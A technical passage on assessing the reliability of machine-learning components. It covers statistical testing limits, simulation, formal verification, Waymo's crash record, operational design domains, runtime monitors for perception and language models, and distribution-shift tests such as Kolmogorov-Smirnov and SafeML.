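Even with unlimited test time, a test measures the error rate only for the mix of conditions it contains. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 0.1 percent of images wrong in clear air and 10 percent wrong in fog. The table shows how the number of errors in 100,000 images changes as fog becomes more common and the model stays the same.

| Share of images with fog | Errors in clear air | Errors in fog | Overall error rate |
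|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 | 100 | 0.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 | 2,000 | 2.1 percent |

The overall error rate is ten times higher, and a larger test would not have predicted the increase. With a million test images drawn from the first mix, engineers would know the error rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, but only for that mix. This is the same kind of covariate shift as in the earlier fog example.

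Engineers who know that fog matters can measure the error rate in fog separately and recalculate the overall rate for any amount of fog. This works well as long as they have identified and recorded the relevant conditions and the error rate within each one stays the same. But the error rate may differ greatly between thin and dense fog, so a shift from one to the other would change the overall rate even if the total share of fog stayed the same.

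Even a perfect test result proves less about conditions that are rare in the test. If a detector makes no errors on 3 million images, its overall error rate is below one in a million at 95 percent confidence. But if only 1 percent of the images contain fog, the test includes 30,000 foggy images, which is only enough to show that the error rate in fog is below one in 10,000 at the same confidence. If none of the images contain snow, the test puts no limit on the error rate in snow.

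Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to predict it from test results in a different environment. Mechanical engineers can build in a margin by testing a beam under more load than it will carry in use. Software usually has no such scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. A detector that copes with dense fog could still miss a person in a patterned coat on a clear day, so fog density doesn't provide such a scale for a camera.

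### Prior evidence and simulation

Engineers can need less testing if they already have good reason to think a system is reliable, because a Bayesian calculation can combine that belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong the belief would have to be for a test of only 1,000 hours to justify even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure. In one of their solutions, the observer must already be 45.8 percent confident that the system will last that long, and the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

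The belief therefore needs its own evidence, such as the track record of the company or its development method. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the new system still has a one-in-ten chance of missing its target. The calculation treats all the projects as alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

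Simulation is more promising for known dangers because it lets engineers concentrate on rare events. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once per million hours of driving. Engineers simulate this event 3,000 times, varying the details, and the car never hits the child. They can then be 95 percent confident that the car would hit the child in fewer than one in 1,000 such events, or less than once per billion hours of driving. Showing the same thing on the road would take 3 billion hours of driving without such a collision.

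Importance sampling is the general form of this method. Engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight each failure by the situation's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The result depends on how often each situation occurs in reality, how faithfully the simulator reproduces what the sensors would detect, and whether the list of situations is complete. Suppose the engineers never thought of an overturned lorry with a white roof, which a car meets once per 10 million hours and always hits. These crashes alone would occur at 100 times the permitted failure rate, and the weighting cannot correct for a situation that the simulator never generates.

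Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has used simulation to study deaths, which are too rare to compare on the road. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids human mistakes, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only a learned system would make, since those would not appear in a record of human crashes.

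### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces samples with mathematical proof. For example, the small braking network from the discussion of code coverage should brake whenever 2v − d is greater than zero, where v is the speed and d the distance to an obstacle. Each of its two units is either at zero or active, so a proof has to examine only four cases.

At speeds up to 20 metres per second, unit 2 outputs zero and the network follows the correct rule at every distance. Above that speed, with unit 1 active, the total becomes 100 − 3v − d, so the network brakes only if d is less than 100 − 3v. At 30 metres per second, it brakes for obstacles within 10 metres when it should brake for those within 60. Above about 33 metres per second, it never brakes. A few lines of algebra reveal this fault, which the tests missed despite full code coverage.

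Real networks have many more cases. With 300 such units there are 2^300 combinations. A solver can rule out most of them in groups, but the worst case still grows exponentially. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver to prove properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance network of about this size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such exact methods at a few thousand neurons. Methods that calculate cautious bounds can handle larger networks, but they sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Both kinds of method need access to the weights, which a supplier may refuse to share.

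The braking network also had a precise rule to check against, but nobody can write one for "pedestrian". Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a chosen one by no more than a small amount per pixel. Such a proof covers far more of these nearby images than any random test could. But it doesn't cover a different pedestrian, and dense fog changes pixels by far more than the proof usually allows. Littlewood and Strigini had raised the more general problem that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its environment, and that description may not match the road.

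### A statistical certificate for black boxes

Levy and Perl propose to certify learned components statistically, without access to their weights. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the input variations the component must tolerate, such as a certain amount of glare. The developer then tests whether the component meets the limit. Levy and Perl rightly insist on separating the two steps, because the acceptable risk is a political decision that engineers should not settle by choosing a convenient threshold.

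A program called RoMA starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many altered versions of it. For each version, RoMA records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed so that they do, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results for many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

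Levy and Perl suggest a limit of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence and point out that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by s or more with a probability of at most e^(−2ns²). Setting this to 0.01, with s equal to one billionth, gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

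A developer who simply counted failures and found none would need

n = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹.

At a billion images per second, the first test would take 73 years and the second about five seconds. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more images because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including failure rates near one half, where samples vary much more than they do for the rare events assumed in a test without failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative, but at this target they are practically useless, and a developer would do better with the simple count.

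Assuming a normal distribution does not solve the problem either. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a sample of a few thousand. A statistical check can confirm that the middle of the curve has the right shape and still miss a small group of images on which the network fails badly. When RoMA's estimates were compared with exact calculations on the collision-avoidance networks, they were within 1 percent of the true probabilities. That is accurate enough to distinguish 94 percent robustness from 90 percent, but a 1 percent error is millions of times larger than a one-in-a-billion probability.

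The proposed test also leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any alteration, because it starts from correctly classified ones. The example of an emergency-braking camera sets the limit per hour of operation, while the program calculates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a limit per hour is very different from the same limit per image, although a single wrong image need not cause a crash. The example is a proof of concept and does not certify a real system.

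Levy and Perl state that their certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs or drift, and becomes invalid if conditions move outside the agreed limits. They propose a runtime monitor to detect this and trigger a fallback, so knowing whether the certificate still applies depends on that monitor.

### Modest targets and service records

Statistical testing is still useful for the many systems that have much easier targets. Showing that a failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without failure, which ten copies can complete in about four months. A hospital can support the claim that a scanning tool misses fewer than one tumour in 100 by testing it on about 300 representative tumours with no misses, or on more tumours if it misses a few. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as an example of a task where people fail often enough that even a moderately dependable machine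 could reduce the risk.

They also reported that engineers could already predict the reliability of many programs accurately at such levels if the tests resembled real use. Engineers can also design the whole system so that no single program needs an extremely low failure rate. Draft British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. Supporting a target of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 successful demands.

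Service records can establish much lower failure rates if a product has many copies in use. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But this evidence accumulated only after the switches were in service, and a large outage interrupted the record in January 1990.

Waymo has published the most extensive service record of a driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. The company compares its crashes with those in police records for the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. For injuries of any kind, it adds an estimate of unreported crashes.

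| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

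An independent study supports the general result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and counted 64 incidents that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

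Their judgements were subjective, though they included doubtful cases to avoid favouring Waymo. Nearly half of the cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. There is also much less evidence in the smaller categories. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes, and its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three. In Waymo's larger and more recent dataset, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

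Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, whose cars are often old and who may be drunk or distracted. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over more than 25 million miles, in which its fleet had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars, so old cars do not explain most of the difference. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

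Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion. The fleet's 271 million miles almost exactly match the RAND figure, but RAND's calculation required a run without any deaths. *Data*, a 2026 news report from Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Waymo was not obviously to blame, but its statistics include crashes regardless of fault. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on similar roads. At that rate, the fleet would have been involved in about six by now. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference.

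The record also falls far short of the aviation target of one failure per billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that would support a failure rate no higher than roughly one per 3.6 million hours, which is almost 300 times the target.

The results describe complete vehicles with several kinds of sensor and remote human assistance, so they do not give the failure rate of any one learned component. They also combine many software versions. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for a comparison, and says it assesses each release separately before deployment. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the current release's safety comes partly from earlier versions.

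The mix of conditions matters here as much as it does for the detector in fog. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, according to Waymo's benchmarks, so a fleet average depends heavily on where the cars drive. The five areas get little or no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Waymo's cars in Phoenix had no reported crashes connected with freeway construction, and the company's millions of miles on city streets could not show whether the cars would handle those sites safely.

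## Specifying normal operation and choosing what to monitor

A runtime monitor compares live conditions with normal ones, so engineers have to define "normal" before they can choose a detector. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) observes that for complex autonomous systems, the operational design domain is often only partly written down, with the rest implicit in the data that the developers collected. A detector fitted to such data will reproduce the gaps and mistakes in its collection. If the team photographed only dry roads, the monitor will treat rain as abnormal even though the car has to drive in it. It will also accept a closed test track as normal if images from one were included by accident.

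### Separate limits for the system and its learned component

EASA's 2024 guidance separates the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system should work, from the operational design domain, which applies only to the learned component. The operational design domain is more detailed, giving the range of each parameter, how often different values should occur, and any cases where one parameter's range depends on another.

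The German Aerospace Center has tried this on a drone standing in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights in which a learned detector used a downward-facing camera to look for people on the landing pad, with puppets playing the people. If it detected anyone, the aircraft had to abort the landing.

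| | Whole aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The engineers chose the detector's limits from the available training data and their judgement. Each limit reflects an effect on the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, higher speed can blur the picture, and a tilted camera changes the outline of a person below. At 70 metres the aircraft is within its own limits but outside the detector's, so nobody should rely on the detector. The same is true below 20 metres, so an air taxi with these limits would need another way to make sure that the pad stays clear during the last 20 metres of the descent.

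ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles, adds the idea of a target operational domain, which is everything the system may meet in use. Nobody can describe this domain completely. The operational design domain is the part that engineers can describe and are willing to take responsibility for, and they must make sure that the system switches off outside it.

### Describing a runway approach

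Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, work through the process for vision-based landing. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the runway, a neural network finds it in the image, and later stages use the result to calculate the aircraft's position. The description starts with a "landing approach cone", which sets ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation.

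| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (one wing lower than the other) | −10° to 10° |

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the domain several times. The runway must have the painted stripes that usually mark its start. The aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway, because an object detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways is the right one. The whole runway must be visible. Finally, they required clear daylight and good weather, because Google Earth Studio, which generated their images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

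That last restriction came from a limit of the tool rather than a requirement of aviation. It is legitimate as long as the aircraft uses the system only on clear days, so Cappi and colleagues negotiate such restrictions with the designers of the whole system. They later removed the need for this one by adding images from Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can show other weather.

Engineers also have to check the conditions against each other. The domain requires the image to show the whole runway, and it permits distances as short as 150 metres from the aiming point. The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 150 metres from it has already crossed the start, and a forward-facing camera cannot show the whole runway. Each condition is reasonable, but together they rule out part of the distance range. Under EASA's definition, engineers should state dependences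 of this kind.

### Translating the conditions into properties of images

The network receives pixels, so the ranges have to become statements about pixels. For the geometry this is a calculation. One matrix converts the position of each runway corner into coordinates centred on the camera, and a second projects those coordinates onto the image. For a runway seen straight ahead, the result is roughly

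width in pixels = focal length in pixels × runway width / distance.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears about 16 pixels wide at 5.6 kilometres and 90 pixels wide at 1 kilometre. The training images must cover the range of sizes that corresponds to the range of distances. A monitor can also check whether a detected box is a plausible size for the distance. For example, a box 400 pixels wide cannot be this runway if satellite navigation shows that the runway is 5 kilometres away.

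Weather is harder to translate into image properties. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it through brightness and contrast, each with a range and a distribution. These may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. This approach loses some information about the cause of a change, because mist, a dirty lens and a pale runway in snow can all lower the contrast.

Other conditions have no obvious numerical measure. For these, Cappi and colleagues ask experts what a person uses to recognise a runway. The four-sided shape, the clear edge and the main markings should be present. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the network must also work without them, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. If an explanation tool indicates that the network relies on the vegetation, the engineers have found a bias to remove. The expected features change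 with distance, since markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway at close range are likely to be invisible from several kilometres away.

### Checking the training data against the description

Cappi and colleagues applied their method to LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of synthetic and real images, and reported that the training positions spanned the whole cone. Dario and colleagues later compared the recorded position and attitude of every training image with the ranges in the table, and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64 percent) were within those ranges.

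The two findings are compatible, because points can fill a cone and also lie outside it. The draft aviation standard ED-324 therefore calls for two-way tracing between the domain and the data, so that every part of the domain has data and all the data belong to the domain. Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 images outside the cone before training their network. They could not check the other conditions in the same way, because the dataset has no record of weather or lighting.

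The surplus images don't necessarily harm a network, and may even make it more robust, but they weaken the evidence. An error rate measured on them partly describes approaches that the aircraft should never fly, and a monitor that uses them as reference data will classify those approaches as normal.

Checking that every part of the domain has data is harder. If engineers divide each of the six parameters into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, and 7,868 images can cover at most 0.8 percent of them. EASA wants the test data to cover the whole domain with the "necessary level of completeness", but does not say how to demonstrate that level.

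Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose leaving out combinations that are impossible or harmless. Their example is a system that warns pilots of a collision. When two aircraft are a minute apart, almost any difference in altitude can still turn into a conflict, but when they are seconds apart, only a small one can. Excluding such combinations reduced the space they had to check by about 60 percent. The method then lists every remaining combination without data, and engineers can turn each one into a new test scenario. It counts a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, so full coverage, like full code coverage, does not guarantee correct behaviour.

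### Three kinds of monitor

The choice of monitor depends on what could go wrong inside and outside the domain. Ferreira and colleagues list several threats to a vision system. A dog may run into the road when the network has no class for dogs. A failing camera may add noise, pedestrians may wear winter coats that were absent from summer training data, and someone may paint lines on the road to mislead the network. These threats need different remedies. A backup camera solves the problem of noise, but it doesn't help with the dog because the network still has no class for it.

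Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they observe. An operating-conditions (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is being used where its designers intended. In the runway study, it compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. In practice, these values would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The monitor's rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them as they would ordinary software. But it cannot detect anything its sensors do not measure. If the camera lens fogs up, the position and attitude readings are unaffected, so the monitor raises no alarm.

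A monitor of the input distribution, or OOD monitor, compares the image itself with the training images. It addresses conditions that belong to the domain but are missing from the training data. Dario and colleagues adapted a simple monitor from Torens and colleagues. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how disordered its pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. A fogged lens removes edges, so this monitor may well catch it, but a lorry parked on the runway barely changes the four numbers, so detecting it would take a method that can interpret the scene. Like any monitor that compares only inputs, it also rejects unusual images that the network handles correctly.

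Torens and colleagues also set fixed limits on the same four properties. A fixed limit removes images that are too dark or blurred to be useful to any detector, while a limit learned from the training data removes images of a kind that was rare in this detector's training data. Each added property excludes more normal images. If each one excludes 2 percent of them and the properties vary independently, four together exclude 1 − 0.98⁴, or almost 8 percent.

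A monitor of the model's own behaviour, or OMS monitor, examines what the network computes. It is meant to catch errors on familiar-looking images within the domain, including images an attacker has subtly altered. Some OMS monitors compare the network's internal values with those recorded during correct predictions. Others use the network's confidence score, estimate its uncertainty, or check its outputs for consistency, for example by flagging a runway that disappears for one frame. A company that buys a network as a closed product may be limited to methods that need only the outputs.

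The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the network being monitored. Whatever causes the network to make errors can also distort the values that the monitor uses. A monitor that checks each detected object also has little to check if the network detects nothing. During a landing, failure to detect a runway suggests a problem, but detecting nothing on a road may just mean that the road is empty.

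Many methods published as out-of-distribution detectors belong in this last group, because they work on the network's internal values or confidence scores and not on the image. Dario and colleagues reclassify them because an alarm from such a method could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. They conclude that engineers should judge these methods by whether the alarms coincide with wrong outputs. The reclassification also matters for a safety case, since two detectors with different names may both depend on the same network and fail together. Usage is not settled, however. Cheng and colleagues present monitors of neuron activity as out-of-distribution detectors, while noting that machine-learning researchers define the term ambiguously. Classifying a method by what it observes is therefore safer than relying on its name.

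Dario and colleagues place the three monitors in series. The checks on operating conditions and on the input do not need the network's output, so they can reject an image before the network processes it. The check on operating conditions comes first because the training data, once filtered, lie inside the domain. This order helps the model monitor, which comes last, because in their experiments it performed much worse than the input monitor on heavily corrupted images. The system uses an output only if all three monitors accept it, so their false alarms accumulate.

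### Choosing and splitting the reference data

The three monitors need different records of normal operation. The first needs only the written limits, and the second needs the training images that lie inside the domain. The third needs the network's internal values for images it got right. Dario and colleagues left out the network's wrong detections so that the monitor would not learn to accept them. Retraining the network makes the third record obsolete, even if the images and the limits stay the same.

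Published work offers limited help with these choices. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that existing tools largely automate detection, but people still do much of the monitor configuration. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

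Engineers also have to set some data aside for choosing thresholds. Images of the same runway are very similar, so if engineers split the data at random, nearly identical images end up on both sides. The network then appears more accurate than it is, and the held-out images are closer to the reference data than images of a new runway will be. An alarm threshold set on these held-out images will be too tight, and the monitor will raise false alarms at unfamiliar airports.

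Dario and colleagues therefore split the data by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation. The test images came from 79 further runways. The equivalent is to split a hospital's scans by patient and a car's drives by route. The number of groups also limits what the data can show. The 1,458 validation images cover only five runways, so they are much better evidence of how images vary along one approach than of how runways differ.

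### Judging single inputs or batches

A monitor can check each input by itself or collect a batch and compare it with the reference data. Suppose the brightness of normal images averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and a camera fault lowers the average to 110. A single image with a brightness of 110 is ordinary, because it is only half a standard deviation below the normal mean. But the average brightness of 100 independent images has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2, so an average of 110 is five standard errors below the normal mean. Comparing batches can also detect a change in how often ordinary images occur, as in the crowded square on market day, where no single image is unusual.

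Batches take time to collect. Cheng and colleagues use the example of a car whose vision system processes ten images a second, and point out that the car keeps moving until the monitor detects an error. A batch of 100 images takes ten seconds to collect, in which time a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres. The batch may have to be even larger, because consecutive images are very similar and 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

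The choice between checking individual inputs and comparing batches usually depends on the decision that follows an alarm. A car that may need to brake for a pedestrian must check the current image. A weekly comparison may be enough to discover that a hospital's new scanner produces darker pictures, because the response is to call an engineer. A system can use both methods, with separate thresholds.

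### When the training data are unavailable

Engineers need the training data to compare new inputs with it, but they often start from a network that someone else has trained. Even the runway detector was a pretrained network, which Dario and colleagues fine-tuned in 20 passes through the runway images. They used the runway images as their reference data, not the data from the network's earlier training. This is a sensible choice for a narrow task, but the monitor may reject images that the network learned to handle in that earlier training.

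Normal operation is harder to specify for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their training data may be secret, and are so varied that similarity to some of them is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The specification then has to come from the intended use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) discusses vehicles and drones that contain such models and recommends a written contract for each learned component. The contract states the assumptions, such as sensor quality and operating conditions, and the properties that the output should have. When an assumption fails, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded. This is a research agenda, not a tested method, and someone still has to detect that an assumption has failed.

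A calibration set of labelled examples from the intended use can take the place of the training data, and engineers use it to set the alarm threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests this on language models as they write their answers. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the answer is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold.

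To set the threshold, engineers choose the largest share ε of good answers that they are willing to interrupt. They then take the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (share of good calibration answers flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of good answers in the calibration set. With 99 good answers and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the next, unseen answer, and it means that a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 good examples. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for nearly every such set, but it sets a lower threshold and so misses more errors.

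Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on math problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent and Mistral-7B solved 26 percent. Both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limit and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. A more complex method, which trains a separate estimator for each step, caught more of the wrong solutions but much later.

The quality of the verifier made a large difference. With Mistral and a limit of about 30 percent, the monitor caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions when it used a verifier trained to check mathematics, but about half when it used the probabilities Mistral gave to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. In tests with harmful conversations, a verifier trained for that dataset caught nearly all of the harmful outputs, while Llama Guard, a general safety model, caught fewer than 80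 percent.

A 30 percent limit on false alarms is generous, and its consequences depend on how often the model is wrong. Of 1,000 solutions by Mistral, 740 are wrong and 260 are right, so the monitor would catch more than 666 errors and raise up to 78 false alarms. With the same rates and a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the monitor would catch 90 errors per 1,000 solutions but interrupt up to 270 correct ones, so up to three in four alarms would be false. Engineers can instead limit the rate of missed errors, but they need enough examples of bad answers to do so, and a low limit produces many false alarms.

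Dario and colleagues classify this as a monitor of the model's behaviour, and it does not check whether conditions have changed. Its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the answers in use. If the users of a mathematics tutor start asking about medicine, the guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor does not detect this. Engineers therefore need to separately compare current requests with those in the calibration set, and they need new labelled examples when the two diverge.

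## Comparing a batch of inputs with the training data

Engineers can compare a batch of live inputs with the reference data using a two-sample test. The test measures how different the two sets are, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This probability is the p-value. At the usual 5 percent level, the test raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens for about one in twenty batches with no shift.

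### The largest gap between two curves

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of values of a single quantity, such as the average brightness of an image. For each set, engineers draw a curve that shows, for every value z, what share of the set is at or below z. This curve is the empirical cumulative distribution function, and it rises in steps from 0 to 1. The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

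D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

Suppose five reference images have brightness values of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and five live images have values of 90, 95, 105, 115 and 125. All the live images are at or below 125, but only three of the five reference images are, so the gap at 125 is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The gap is no larger at any other value, so D is 0.4. With so few images, chance could easily produce a gap this large.

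For n live samples and m reference samples, the distance that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time is approximately

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

With 120 live samples and 10,000 reference samples, the square root is 0.092 and the critical distance is about 0.125. Collecting more reference data would hardly help, because even an unlimited amount would lower the critical distance to just 0.124. The size of the live batch matters much more. The table uses the earlier example of a camera whose normal images have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and assumes that brightness is normally distributed.

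| Live images | Critical distance | Drop in average brightness that produces this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.35 | 18 |
| 120 | 0.125 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 1 |

A fault that lowers the average brightness by 10 produces a gap of about 0.20, so 120 independent images would usually be enough to detect it. A shift that affects only some of the images is harder to detect. If only one image in ten changes, the true curves cannot differ by more than 0.10, however extreme the changed images are, so a batch of 120 will often miss the shift.

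### Other distances

The KS distance is the largest gap between the curves. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves. The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps over the whole range. The Anderson-Darling distance does the same but gives extra weight to the two ends, where the extreme values lie.

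The table compares three of these distances for changes to the same camera.

| Change | KS | Kuiper | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness falls from 120 to 110 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation rises from 20 to 40 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 1 percent of images turn completely white (255) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.35 |

When some images become darker and others brighter but the average stays the same, the live curve is above the reference curve at the dark end and below it at the bright end. The Kuiper distance adds the two gaps. Its critical distance for 120 images, about 0.16, is higher than that of the KS distance, but in the second row the Kuiper distance is twice its limit, while the KS distance exceeds its own by less than a third. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far the values have moved and has the same unit as the measurement, here brightness, so an engineer cannot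 reuse a Wasserstein limit for a different quantity.

### The SafeML procedure

*SafeML* proposed a runtime monitor that uses these distances. Before deployment, engineers train a classifier on data they trust, then store one curve for each feature, or measured input variable, in each class. A pedestrian detector that used four features would need eight curves, four for "pedestrian" and four for "no pedestrian".

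During operation, the monitor collects live inputs in a buffer. These inputs have no labels, so the monitor sorts them by the classifier's predictions, draws new curves and measures their distance from the stored ones. If the distances are small, the system continues to rely on the classifier. If the buffer does not yet contain enough data for a reliable estimate, the monitor collects more. If the distances are large, a person or another automatic controller takes over.

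Sorting images by predicted class can make missed pedestrians hard for the monitor to detect. Their images go into the "no pedestrian" group, and if they make up only 2 percent of that group, they can create a gap of at most 0.02 between the curves. Sorting also removes most of the effect of label shift, because the curves within each class hardly change when pedestrians become more common but look the same.

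### From distance to estimated accuracy

*SafeML* also uses the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The argument starts with two classes whose distributions overlap. In the overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and its total error is

P(error) = ∫ min[P(C₁) p(x|C₁), P(C₂) p(x|C₂)] dx,

where P(C₁) is the frequency of class 1 and p(x|C₁) describes the inputs that belong to it. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^λ b^(1−λ) for any λ between 0 and 1, and this gives an upper limit on the error, known as the Chernoff bound. *SafeML* then applies the same measure of overlap to the training data and the live data of a single class. If they overlap completely, it treats the classifier as accurate.

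This last step does not follow from the bound. The bound limits the error of the best possible classifier for separating two classes, but it does not limit the error of a particular classifier on data that resembles its training data.

The paper's experiment on the XOR dataset shows the consequence. Its points form four clusters at the corners of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the classes. The table gives the estimated accuracy of five classifiers and their lowest true accuracy over ten test runs.

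| Classifier | Estimate from KS | Estimate from Wasserstein | Estimate from Anderson-Darling | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The accuracy estimates are close for the four good classifiers and much too high for the linear one, which did little better than chance. *SafeML* argues that overestimating a classifier's error does not endanger safety, but the method underestimated the linear classifier's error. Each feature in XOR data, taken separately, has the same distribution in both classes. A classifier that swapped every label would therefore always be wrong, yet its curves would match the stored ones and the method would estimate its accuracy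 as 1.

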